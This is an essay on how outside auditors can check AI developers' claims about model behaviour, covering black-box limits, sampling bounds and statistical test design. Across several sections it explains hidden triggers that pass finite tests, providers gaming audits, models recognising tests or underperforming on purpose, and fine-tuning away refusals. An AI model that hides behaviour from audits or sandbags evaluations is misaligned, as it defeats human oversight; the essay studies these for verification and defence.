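# Verifying AI developers' claims about model behaviour from outside

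## Why outsiders cannot see inside a deployed neural network

Companies that train large neural networks publish claims about the networks' behaviour, for example that a model refuses to help with weapons, scores 90% on a medical exam, or treats job applicants of different backgrounds alike. Outside auditors, who may be regulators, contractors or independent researchers, check such claims without taking the developer's word for them. Most start with very little information. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent audits of the leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) conclude that people outside those companies have no dependable way to tell whether the companies' claims about safety and security are true.

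Part of the difficulty is secrecy. Another part would remain if the secrecy ended tomorrow, because of what a neural network is.

### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a long calculation that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a simple fixed rule to the total. A common rule, ReLU (rectified linear unit), leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Training determines the weights, among which engineers usually count the constants, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. One run from input to output is called a forward pass. The intermediate numbers that the units produce are called activations, and they change with every input.

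Here is a network small enough to work by hand. It takes one whole number x, and its four middle units compute:

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(x − 699), h3 = ReLU(x − 700), h4 = ReLU(x − 701)

The output is 2·h1 + 0·h2 + 0·h3 + 0·h4. For the input 3, the activations are 3, 0, 0 and 0, and the output is 6. For the input 702, the activations are 702, 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 1,404. The network doubles its input. The last three units do not affect the output because their output weights are zero.

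A large language model does the same sort of arithmetic on text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into numbers. The forward pass ends in one score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a formula converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next one. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* gives an example in which the user writes a one-word greeting. The probability that the reply begins with "Hello" is about 73%, against 27% for "Hi". Halving the temperature would change these to roughly 88% and 12%. The same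 question can therefore get different answers from an unchanged model, so a claim about a model's behaviour is usually a claim about how often something happens.

### What reaches the user and what stays behind

Most people use the strongest models through a hosted service. The weights stay on the provider's computers, and the user sends text and gets text back. In OpenAI's interface, the response also includes an identifier, a time stamp, the model's name, the reason the text stopped, and a token count. The user may request log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens), but only for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. Some models do not provide log-probabilities at all. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes an error message that rules them out for reasoning models.

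The weights and activations never leave the provider's machines. The system prompt, the instructions that the company running a service places ahead of the user's text, usually doesn't either. Filters may also screen inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that someone who sees only answers cannot study such a filter separately from the model behind it. A refusal could come from the filter or the model, unless the provider indicates which.

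Many recent models also generate a long stretch of intermediate reasoning that users cannot read before they answer. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the documentation for this feature of its Claude models, no setting returns the raw reasoning. A user can request a summary, but a different model writes it, so an auditor who relies on the summary is relying on that model's account of the reasoning. The newer models show no summary by default. Anthropic does send the full reasoning to the user's software, but encrypted, so that the software can send it back with the next message. Anthropic says it hides the reasoning to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement. In one sample response there, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer pays for all of them but can read only about a seventh.

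Outsiders also cannot easily tell which model is answering. Providers can store each weight in 16 bits, or round it to 8 or 4 to save memory, and the rounding can change some answers. The response has no field showing how many bits were used. The provider chooses the model name in the response, and only some of OpenAI's model names include a date. The interface has a "system fingerprint" that was meant to help users notice changes to the underlying system, but OpenAI now lists it as deprecated. Outsiders cannot see the training data either.

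### Two networks that pass the same test

This matters even if the auditor can ask many questions, as a second toy network shows. Network B has the same four middle units as the network above (network A) and differs only in its output weights, which are 2, 5, −10 and 5 instead of 2, 0, 0 and 0.

| Input | Activations | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 699 | 699, 0, 0, 0 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
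| 700 | 700, 1, 0, 0 | 1,400 | 1,405 |
| 701 | 701, 2, 1, 0 | 1,402 | 1,402 |
| 702 | 702, 3, 2, 1 | 1,404 | 1,404 |

Suppose the developer claims that its network doubles every whole number, but the network gets 700 wrong. The auditor could test every other number from 0 to a billion and find no fault. Adding 700 to the list would catch this network, but for any finite list, some network answers everything on it correctly and gets something else wrong. A developer who knows the list in advance can build such a network deliberately. The answers establish how the network behaves on the questions asked. To conclude more than that, the auditor needs an assumption, for instance that the questions are a random sample of the inputs that matter.

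A tester cannot try every possible prompt on a language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different prompts of just 20 tokens. The tester can sample inputs at random instead, and Srivastava (2026) calculates how many are needed in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*. If a test input triggers the hidden behaviour with probability ε, the tester needs 1/ε inputs on average to trigger it once, and ln(1/η)/ε inputs to trigger it with probability at least 1 − η. For network B, with inputs drawn at random from 0 to 999, that means 1,000 inputs on average and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. If the trigger appears once in a million test inputs, a 95% chance requires about three million.

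Faults that are rare in testing are often more common in use, which makes them harder to tolerate. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and then sold to someone who lives where it snows all winter. Suppose a trigger appears in one test input in a million but in half of real inputs, and that it always causes harm while other inputs never do. By Srivastava's bound, after 100,000 random test questions, any estimate of the real rate of harm will still be off by at least 11 percentage points on average in the worst case. Choosing each question in light of earlier answers does not solve the problem either, because if triggers make up a fraction ε of the possible inputs and are scattered among them at random, m questions find one with probability at most mε, however the tester chooses them.

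These worst-case results assume a model whose outputs exactly match a safe model's until the trigger appears. Many real faults probably also affect outputs on similar inputs, which gives a good tester clues. But an auditor who sees only outputs cannot tell which kind of model they are testing.

### Open weights and the second kind of opacity

An auditor who has network B's weights can work out what it does. The weights 5, −10 and 5 produce a spike at 700 and cancel out everywhere else, and a few lines of algebra prove that the network doubles every whole number except 700. The program code alone would not help, because A and B run identical code and differ only in those three weights.

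Outsiders cannot read a large model's behaviour from its weights, even when the weights are public. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported on 29 October that the French company had put the weights of its newest model online. Only some of the weights are used to produce any given token, but Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, puts that number at 49 billion. Anyone with enough storage can download and inspect all the weights, but they contain no statement of what the model will do when someone asks it for help with a cyberattack.

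Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016) separates three sources of opacity in machine learning: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the public's lack of technical training, and a mismatch between the way these systems compute and the way people reason. Expert auditors have the technical training, so only the first and third matter here. A developer can choose to end its secrecy, but the mismatch remains even after full disclosure.

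A neural network's weights are hard to interpret because nobody writes them. A training procedure repeatedly adjusts all of them together to improve the model's predictions, and no step gives any single weight a job that a person could name. The weights' values are also a poor guide to behaviour. In some networks, doubling the weight that feeds a unit and halving the weight that leads out of it leaves every output unchanged. Two networks that share most of their weights can also behave differently. Comparing two weight files number by number therefore shows whether they are identical, but little else.

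Researchers have tools for finding structure in a model's weights and activations, and these tools help. Srivastava calculates how many samples a tester with a probe needs. A probe is a detector that reads the model's internals and flags the hidden condition. If the probe is perfect and the samples come from real use, about 39,000 are enough to estimate the rate of harm to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, however rare the trigger was in testing. This is a large improvement on using the model's answers alone, but it requires someone to have already built a probe for a condition that perhaps nobody has noticed yet.

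With the most capable models, outsiders face both kinds of opacity at once. In the ranking by a composite index of capability in Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026), the top four models as of 1 September were closed and the next four were open. A model called open may still be only partly disclosed. Of sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined, none came with the full recipe for its training data. For Mistral's previous large model, the entry *Mistral Large 3* in the European Open Source AI Index, a public database, lists the weights as available but notes that the company provides no information on the data behind them.

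### Why developers keep the weights private

A model's weights are nearly the whole product. According to Franzen, Mistral trained Large 4 for about two months on 4,000 specialised chips, or nearly six million chip-hours. A thief who copied the weights, a file of around two terabytes at 16 bits per weight, would have the trained model without paying to train it. Brundage and colleagues include model theft among the risks that auditors should examine.

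Releasing a model's weights also raises the risk of misuse, because many safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and the power to close an account, belong to the hosted service and not to the model. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues recommend this kind of training to auditors as a way to uncover dangerous abilities that a model does not normally show, but attackers can use it too. No one can recall published weights, which may be why even Mistral planned about three weeks of testing with developers, security specialists and government authorities before releasing them.

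Trade secrets and privacy are the last of the usual reasons for restricting outside access. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that companies limit auditors' access to protect their proprietary methods and data, and that opening these up can create security and privacy risks. Models can sometimes reproduce passages of their training text, including personal details, so the weights may also be sensitive. Cen and Alur add that auditors have limited money and expertise and could not make use of everything even if they had it.

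These are serious reasons, but they do not cover everything that providers withhold. They apply most strongly to weights and user data. They are a much weaker explanation for why a customer cannot find out whether the model changed on a given day, since an exact version number is of little use to a thief. They are also reasons not to show the weights to everybody, but not necessarily reasons to refuse access to a few people under strict terms. Brundage and colleagues note that companies already open confidential records to financial auditors and prospective buyers.

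An auditor's options therefore depend on the access the developer grants. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, roughly as any ChatGPT user can. White-box access also lets the auditor examine the weights and activations, or compute with them. What Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, and Brundage and colleagues would extend it to interviews with staff. A developer can also use cryptographic methods to prove certain facts about its weights without revealing them.

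## The case for outside checks, and the objections to it

Giving outsiders access takes a developer time and money and carries some risk, so anyone who asks for it needs a good reason. The usual reason is that a developer knows far more about its model than anyone else and gains from favourable reports. High scores and a clean safety record attract customers and investors and make regulators less likely to step in. Hospitals buy models, software firms build products on them, and governments decide that no new law is needed, all on the strength of developers' claims, so they need evidence that does not rest on the developer's word.

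The case for outside checks does not depend on anyone lying. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on average. Its developer gives it a 100-question test five times, with fresh questions each time, and publishes the best result. The published score will be about 85% on average. The score is real, but a reader who doesn't know about the other four results will think the model is better than it is.

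Honest corrections can be hard to follow from outside too. OpenAI announced its Astra model on 3 September 2026 in a blog post that included scores for rival models, and Fortune (2026) compared snapshots of the page. One score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 test rose from 98.6% in the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.99% in the live post. OpenAI said that it always verifies results before publication and that such adjustments are normal. Readers had a second source for at least the ARC-AGI-3 figure, because the organisation behind the test had measured 99.9% itself, though only with a particular set-up.

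### Verifiable claims

By 2020, many companies had published ethical principles for AI, but these were not binding, and outsiders could seldom tell whether a company followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), whose 59 authors included employees of OpenAI and Google, argued that developers should make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. For example, "The model approves equally qualified men and women at rates within two percentage points of each other" is verifiable in a way that "We take fairness seriously" is not. The evidence does not have to amount to proof, and Brundage and colleagues expected the attainable certainty to vary from claim to claim.

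They compared AI with aviation, where passengers rely on technology, laws and institutions rather than an aircraft maker's publicity. They also thought developers would benefit, because a company that can confirm its competitors follow good safety practices feels less pressure to cut corners to keep up.

The report made ten recommendations, and developers have since acted on several. On auditing, it recommended only a task force to study how outside audits might work and who would pay for them, but practice has gone further. By August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, was describing how its members use outside assessments to confirm claims about dangerous capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) also presents such evaluations as additional evidence for a developer's claims. According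 to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), key AI companies had committed by September 2026 to letting outside evaluators see their operations.

Some of the other proposals have also caught on. Developers now routinely hire people to attack their models before release, a practice called red teaming, and Anthropic and OpenAI have paid bounties to outsiders who get past their safeguards. Nvidia sells AI chips with security features of the kind the report called for. Incident sharing has progressed less. The report proposed that developers volunteer information about incidents, but the public AI Incident Database still depends largely on news reports.

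Most of the published evidence still comes from the developers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about new models. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive money from the developers whose models they help evaluate, which raises a question about their independence.

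### OpenAI's o3 and the FrontierMath score

In December 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a model called o3. Fortune (2025) reported that it scored a little over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored less than 2%. On 18 April 2025 Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, published results from its own test of the released o3, which scored about 10%. *OpenAI’s o3* (Crouse, 2025) covered the discrepancy.

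Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists three innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, which is the software that lets a model run code and organise its work. It may have let the model compute for longer on each problem. It may also have used an earlier set of 180 problems, where Epoch used 290. The difference in problem sets probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If those 45 problems were all in the later set, a model that solved only them would still have scored about 16% on it.

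Another explanation is that OpenAI had changed the model. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one it had shown in December and gave users less computing power per question. The foundation saw a similar drop on its own ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. The December model scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with far more. The released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium, and on high it returned too few answers for a reliable score.

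So both FrontierMath figures may well be accurate, but they describe different models, both called o3, tested under different conditions. A customer who relied on the December figure would have expected too much from the product. Meta caused similar confusion that April, when the version of Llama 4 it entered on a public leaderboard was not the one it released.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see all of them and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know about it. Outsiders could not rule out that OpenAI had trained o3 on the solutions, though the arrangement does not show that it did. A result on problems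 whose solutions OpenAI had never seen would have been more convincing.

Epoch's test had faults of its own. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The ranking of models stayed much the same afterwards, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that scores rose across the board, so the 10% figure from April 2025 was probably too low. The errors presumably lowered OpenAI's figure too, in which case they would not explain the gap. An outside check can be wrong, but Epoch publishes its prompt, its scoring rules and a list of its corrections, so readers can work out which results to revise.

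### Meta and the Japanese regulators' searches

The other case concerns advertisements, but the same thing could happen in a test of an AI model. Jeff Horwitz reported it for Reuters on 31 December 2025 (reprinted in Carrier Management, 2025). In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta, which owns both, feared that Japan would make it verify the identity of every advertiser. Meta estimated that verifying all advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of its revenue.

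Meta runs a public, searchable library of the advertisements on its platforms, and its staff realised that the regulators were searching it as a simple test of how well Meta was dealing with scams. According to internal documents that Reuters reviewed, staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scam advertisements, then repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted whatever looked fraudulent. One memo reported fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, with none in the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then drew up keyword lists for other countries, meant to "mimic what regulators may search for".

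Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading. He said the company had removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library, and that users' reports of scams had fallen by half over the past year. The deletions removed real scams, but they also spoiled the regulators' test. A search for a celebrity's name is informative only if the advertisements it finds are typical of the rest, and they stop being typical once the company cleans up that particular search. The same problem arises with a network that correctly doubles every number on the auditor's list but gets a number outside it wrong.

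Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) show in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* why an audit is weak when the company can see the questions, by calculating how little a dishonest provider would have to change. Suppose an auditor sends a model 400 applications, 200 from each of two groups, and the difference between the groups' approval rates exceeds the permitted limit by one percentage point. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by half a point, so the provider can pass by altering two of the 400 answers, without changing the model.

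### Reputation and liability

Some people think the market and the courts already discipline developers enough. A developer that exaggerates will lose customers, and one whose model does harm may have to pay damages. The o3 case lends this some support, since the lower figure came out within days of the model's release, but it came out because an outside institute ran the test. Customers can judge whether a model writes good code, but each of them sees only a few of its answers, so they are unlikely to notice that it refuses 97% of requests for help with a weapon when its developer claims 99.9%, or that it turns down one group of job applicants slightly too often.

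A developer's reputation suffers only for conduct that people find out about. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported in July that a third-party review had found that the leading AI companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols.

Liability has the same weakness, and the sums involved can make it worse. A penalty deters a company that considers only money if the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it exceeds the company's gain from the conduct. A November 2025 Reuters article, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, describes how Meta weighed this. In internal documents, Meta estimated that it made $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskiest scam advertisements, and it anticipated penalties of up to $1 billion. According to one document, this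 revenue almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. Stone said the documents gave a selective view and denied that Meta's policy was to act only when forced.

In Taiwan, by contrast, Meta verified its advertisers ahead of the deadline. Taiwan had threatened to fine it $180,000 for each scam advertisement from an unverified advertiser, and Meta's staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit there. Liability can work when the penalty is large enough and the authorities can establish that someone broke the rule. They can fairly easily establish whether an advertiser has shown identification, but a court or regulator would need the kind of evidence that an outside check produces to establish how often a language model gives dangerous answers.

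### The risk to the weights

Developers reasonably worry about theft of the weights, but this concern applies to only some kinds of checking. Black-box queries require no access to the weights, and an auditor who needs the weights can work on the developer's machines and take away only the results.

Developers have given outside evaluators considerable access. For its Frontier Risk Report, the evaluation organisation METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and it could publish without their approval, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Because of confidentiality, METR left out some of the supporting context. It did not mark each omission, so readers can't tell exactly where something is missing. Other agreements give the developer more control. Some have an exit clause that lets the developer withhold bad findings, in which case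 the public learns only that a review took place.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues for protecting the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's. A developer that learns the test questions can prepare for them, as Meta did with the regulators' searches, so an arrangement that guards only the developer's secrets may protect the model's weights but make the test useless.

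### How companies respond to what evaluators find

A more damaging objection is that outside evaluations make little difference. The best evidence for this comes from the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published on 18 November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations issued between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 findings about leading models. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might count as a safety hazard under the developers' own published frameworks, and 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

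The study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company for 154 of the 179, or 86%. To count, a response had to be a definite measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company publicly linked to the finding. Governments did little more. The study documents some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

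The study is good evidence that publishing a finding does not reliably produce a visible response. It does not show that companies ignored 86% of the serious problems, because a company may fix a fault without saying so or without crediting the people who found it. The count would also miss a developer that behaved more carefully because it expected a test. But outsiders can't give companies credit for repairs they can't see, and a company that wanted the credit could announce the repair.

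It is weaker as an argument against checking. A hospital that learns a claim is false can decline to buy the model, whatever the developer does next. The authors also conclude that evaluation needs formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing faults and checking the fixes, as in the oversight of food, drugs and finance. Brundage and colleagues said in 2020 that being able to verify claims would not be enough by itself, and that governments and standards bodies would also have to give developers the right incentives.

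### Relying on experts nobody can inspect

The last objection is that neural networks are not unusual in being opaque. Nobody can read a surgeon's mind either, yet people let surgeons operate on them. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) develops this comparison in detail. Societies license surgeons based on training, examinations and supervised practice, then monitor their results, hold them liable for malpractice, and withdraw their licences if necessary. None of this requires a theory of how a particular surgeon thinks.

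Konrad and colleagues accept that studying a model's internals can reveal faults that tests miss, but they reject the demand that an explanation of those internals should decide whether anyone may use the model, which they call the open-box fallacy. They argue that such an explanation is unnecessary where people can check the outputs independently, and insufficient where nobody monitors the system or answers for its mistakes. Finding information about a hazard inside a model also doesn't ensure that its answers are safe. In one clinical study they cite, how well researchers could detect a hazard in a model's internal representations exceeded how well the model's answers dealt with it by 53 percentage points.

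One argument against making internal inspection the deciding test also supports outside verification. It comes with a proposal to require six things before anyone uses a model for a high-stakes purpose: a defined area of use, independent checks, monitoring after release, a named party who is responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each is scored 0 or 1 and the lowest score is the result, so a model with excellent test results but no independent check gets 0.

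The comparison with surgeons also shows how much is missing. A review cited in the paper found that only 9.0% of the documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States included a forward-looking study of performance after release. We also learn less from examining a model than from examining a person. Someone who passes a surgical examination can usually manage easier, related tasks, but a model may do well on one task and badly on another that looks almost the same. Konrad and colleagues therefore want permission to cover a specific use rather than the model in general. Models can also often recognise a test. Shown one transcript from a test and one from real use, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Other researchers have trained or prompted models to do badly on purpose in tests of dangerous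 abilities. An auditor who suspects this has good reason to look inside the model as well, which Konrad and colleagues accept as one source of evidence among several.

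## Stating a claim so that it can be checked

Before testing a developer's claim, an auditor needs to know what result would show that it is false. No result would disprove "our model is safe". If the model explains how to break into someone's email account, the developer can reply that the information was already public, or that "safe" never meant perfect. Many published claims are still not verifiable in the sense that Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury tried to check 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. Only 21% were directly verifiable. The main faults were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and missing access to things an outsider would need.

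### From "safe" to a statement that can fail

The claim that model M gives harmful answers to fewer than 1 in 100 requests of a stated kind is much easier to check than the claim that it is "safe", but the developer still has to specify the details.

| Part of the claim | Loose version | Version an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "Our model" | M: one file of weights, with a fixed system prompt, filters and temperature |
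| Inputs | "Dangerous requests" | English requests for help breaking into another person's account, drawn at random from a pool of 50,000 |
| Scoring rule | "Harmful" | Two raters follow written instructions, and at least one marks the answer as usable help |
| Threshold | "Rarely" | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| Permitted error | None given | A model at or above the threshold passes at most 5% of the time |

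A checkable claim has to specify more than the model's name or weights. OpenAI used the name o3 for two different models, and a new system prompt or filter can change a model's answers while its weights stay the same.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, treat a rate like this one as an average. Let D(x) be the probability of drawing request x, and let f(x) be 1 if M's answer to x is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then:

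rate = Σ D(x) · f(x)

The sum runs over all possible requests. D describes where the requests come from, and f depends on both the model and the scoring rule. Changing D, the model or the scoring rule can change the rate, so the developer needs a new certificate after any such change.

The choice of D can decide the result by itself. Suppose M refuses every blunt request but helps with one in ten of those framed as fiction. If 2% of the pool is framed as fiction, M's rate is 0.2% and it passes comfortably. If 30% is, the rate is 3% and M fails.

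Auditors sometimes generate requests by computer because real ones are private or expensive to collect, but the result then applies only to the generated requests. If an auditor knew that the probability of any set of requests was at most two percentage points higher in real use than in the generated data, then a behaviour that occurred on 1% of generated requests would occur on at most 3% of real ones. Couteau and colleagues warn that establishing such a bound is a separate problem that may take a great many samples.

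Couteau and colleagues suggest that the parties first fix the model, the request generator and the scoring rule, and then use a future public number, such as a lottery result, to select the requests. That way, neither side can pick convenient requests, and the developer cannot fit the model to them in advance.

Scoring is hard because people disagree about what is harmful, and even small disagreements matter when the fault is rare. If the developer's raters and the auditor's raters differ on 1% of answers, one team may find a fault rate of 0.5% and the other 1.5%, though both followed the instructions. Couteau and colleagues' method lets the two sides score separately, but it works only if the gap between an acceptable result and an unacceptable one is more than twice the two sides' average disagreement. If that gap is half a percentage point, they would have to disagree on fewer than 1 answer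 in 400.

Human judgement also limits what a developer can prove without revealing its data. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that such proofs are impossible in general when the result depends on an outside source, such as a physician's opinion or a laboratory test. Their argument uses an idealised source that gives random answers. The proofs become possible if the source digitally signs each answer. For the claim about M, the raters would sign each verdict, and everyone else would have to trust them to sign only honest ones.

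### How many requests

Suppose M's true rate is exactly 1 in 100. The chance that n independent requests produce no harmful answer is 0.99^n, and the auditor wants this to be at most 5%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

So if M answers 299 requests and none of the answers is harmful, the auditor can rule out a rate of 1 in 100 or more with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the rate gives the approximate number of requests needed, because ln(20) is almost exactly 3. Ruling out a rate of one in a million or more therefore takes about three million harmless answers, as many requests as a tester needs to find a one-in-a-million trigger. If rating each answer costs $2, the test for 1 in 100 costs about $600 and the test for one in a million costs about $6 million.

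The 95% figure means that a model that breaks the claim will pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that the claim has a 95% probability of being true. This limit holds only if the developer takes the test once. A model with a rate of exactly 1% has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, so the developer should have to disclose every attempt.

This short test can fail a good model. A model with a rate of 1 in 1,000, a tenth of the claimed limit, still has a 26% chance of failing by giving at least one harmful answer in 299. A longer test can support the same bound while allowing one harmful answer in 473 requests, or two in 628. An auditor who wants a 90% chance of passing a model with a rate of 0.5%, but at most a 5% chance of passing one with a rate of 1%, needs about 2,550 requests and can allow up to 17 harmful answers.

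The auditor has to choose one of these rules before seeing any results. If the auditor plans for 299 requests, but extends the test to 473 after finding one harmful answer and passes the model if there are no more, a model with a rate of 1% will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

The calculation also assumes that requests are drawn independently. An auditor learns much less from 300 rewordings of the same ten requests than from 300 separate requests. Claims about small groups need larger samples. If one request in twenty is in Welsh, a random sample needs about 6,000 requests to include 299 Welsh ones, unless the auditor can draw Welsh requests directly. If raters miss a fifth of the harmful answers, the auditor needs 373 clean results instead of 299.

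Finally, the test counts one answer per request, but real users can try again. If each answer to some request has a 1% chance of being harmful, a user who asks 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A developer making a claim about persistent users needs a different scoring rule, such as one that counts a request as a failure if any of 100 answers is harmful.

### Rates, "never", training and identity

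The claim about M concerns a rate, so a random sample is the right kind of evidence for it. Developers also make three other kinds of claim that a random sample cannot establish.

A single counterexample refutes a claim that a model never does something, such as "M never gives a harmful answer", but no number of clean answers proves it. If n randomly sampled answers are all clean, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of harmful answers is about 3/n, which is always above zero. After three million clean answers, the true rate could still be nearly one in a million, or about 100 harmful answers a day for a service that handles 100 million such requests daily.

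Proving that a model never does something requires reasoning about all inputs at once, as in the few lines of algebra for the toy network that failed only at 700. Formal methods can prove some narrow properties of neural networks, such as local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input do not change the answer. But the computation required can grow very quickly. According to *Certified but Private* (2026), an earlier method called FairProof goes through every possible combination of active and inactive units, so its proving time grows exponentially with the number of units. Four units have 16 combinations, and 300 have about 10^90. A proof also needs an exact definition of the forbidden behaviour, which nobody has for "harmful".

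Ordinary software can sometimes guarantee that a certain output never reaches the user, even when the model can't. For example, a filter that deletes every 16-digit number stops any card number in that form from getting through, whatever the model produces. An auditor can check this by reading the filter's code and confirming that every answer passes through it.

Claims about training, such as "we did not train M on the test questions", are about the past. M's answers may refute such a claim, for example if M recites a test question word for word, but if M doesn't recite one, that proves little. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs the training data, code and logs, along with some reason to believe that they are complete and that the developer used them to produce M. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of checking as hard but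 necessary if disclosure rules are to change what developers do.

The remaining kind of claim, about identity, is that customers use the same model the auditor tested. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that customers of a hosted service have no guarantee of this. Good test results don't provide one, since the provider could change the model afterwards. The evidence has to connect each later answer to the tested weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard cryptographic approach. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that binds the developer to one set of weights without revealing them, and then proves that the committed model produced each answer.

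Customers often want to know several of these things at once. The claim "The model you are using responds harmfully to fewer than 1 in 100 requests" is about both a rate and an identity. Evidence for the rate is of little use to customers without evidence that the model tested is the one they are using.

### Why better models are harder to check

As models improve, developers will presumably want to claim lower rates of harm, and each tenfold reduction in the claimed rate makes the test ten times as long. In *The Verification Tax*, Wang (2026) proves a related result about calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model is 90% confident in each of 1,000 answers, about 900 of them will be right.

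Suppose an auditor has m questions with known answers, and the model gets a fraction ε of them wrong. Wang shows that in the worst case, any estimate of the model's average calibration gap will be off by an amount of the order of

(L·ε/m)^(1/3)

where L limits how sharply the gap can change as the model's confidence changes. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions. With an error rate of 15% and L = 1, the formula gives 2.2 percentage points. If the error rate falls to 1.5%, it gives 1.0 point. The estimate has become more precise, but the error rate has fallen much faster, so the uncertainty has grown from about a seventh of the error rate to about two thirds of it. Better models are harder to check in this relative sense. Just to detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate, the auditor needs about 1/ε questions.

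Wang's result assumes that the calibration gap changes smoothly with confidence and that many of the model's confidence scores lie close to its actual accuracy. The bounds describe the worst case, so a particular model may be easier to check. An auditor who can choose which confidence levels to test gets a much smaller uncertainty, of the order of √(ε/m), which is about 0.3 points in the first MMLU example.

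The correct answers have to come from outside the model. Wang shows that without them, no method can guarantee a better estimate of the calibration gap than guessing 0.5 without running a test, even if a second model acts as the judge. These theorems don't cover harmful answers, but for those, dividing 3 by the rate leads to a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions.

### Does the measure match the worry?

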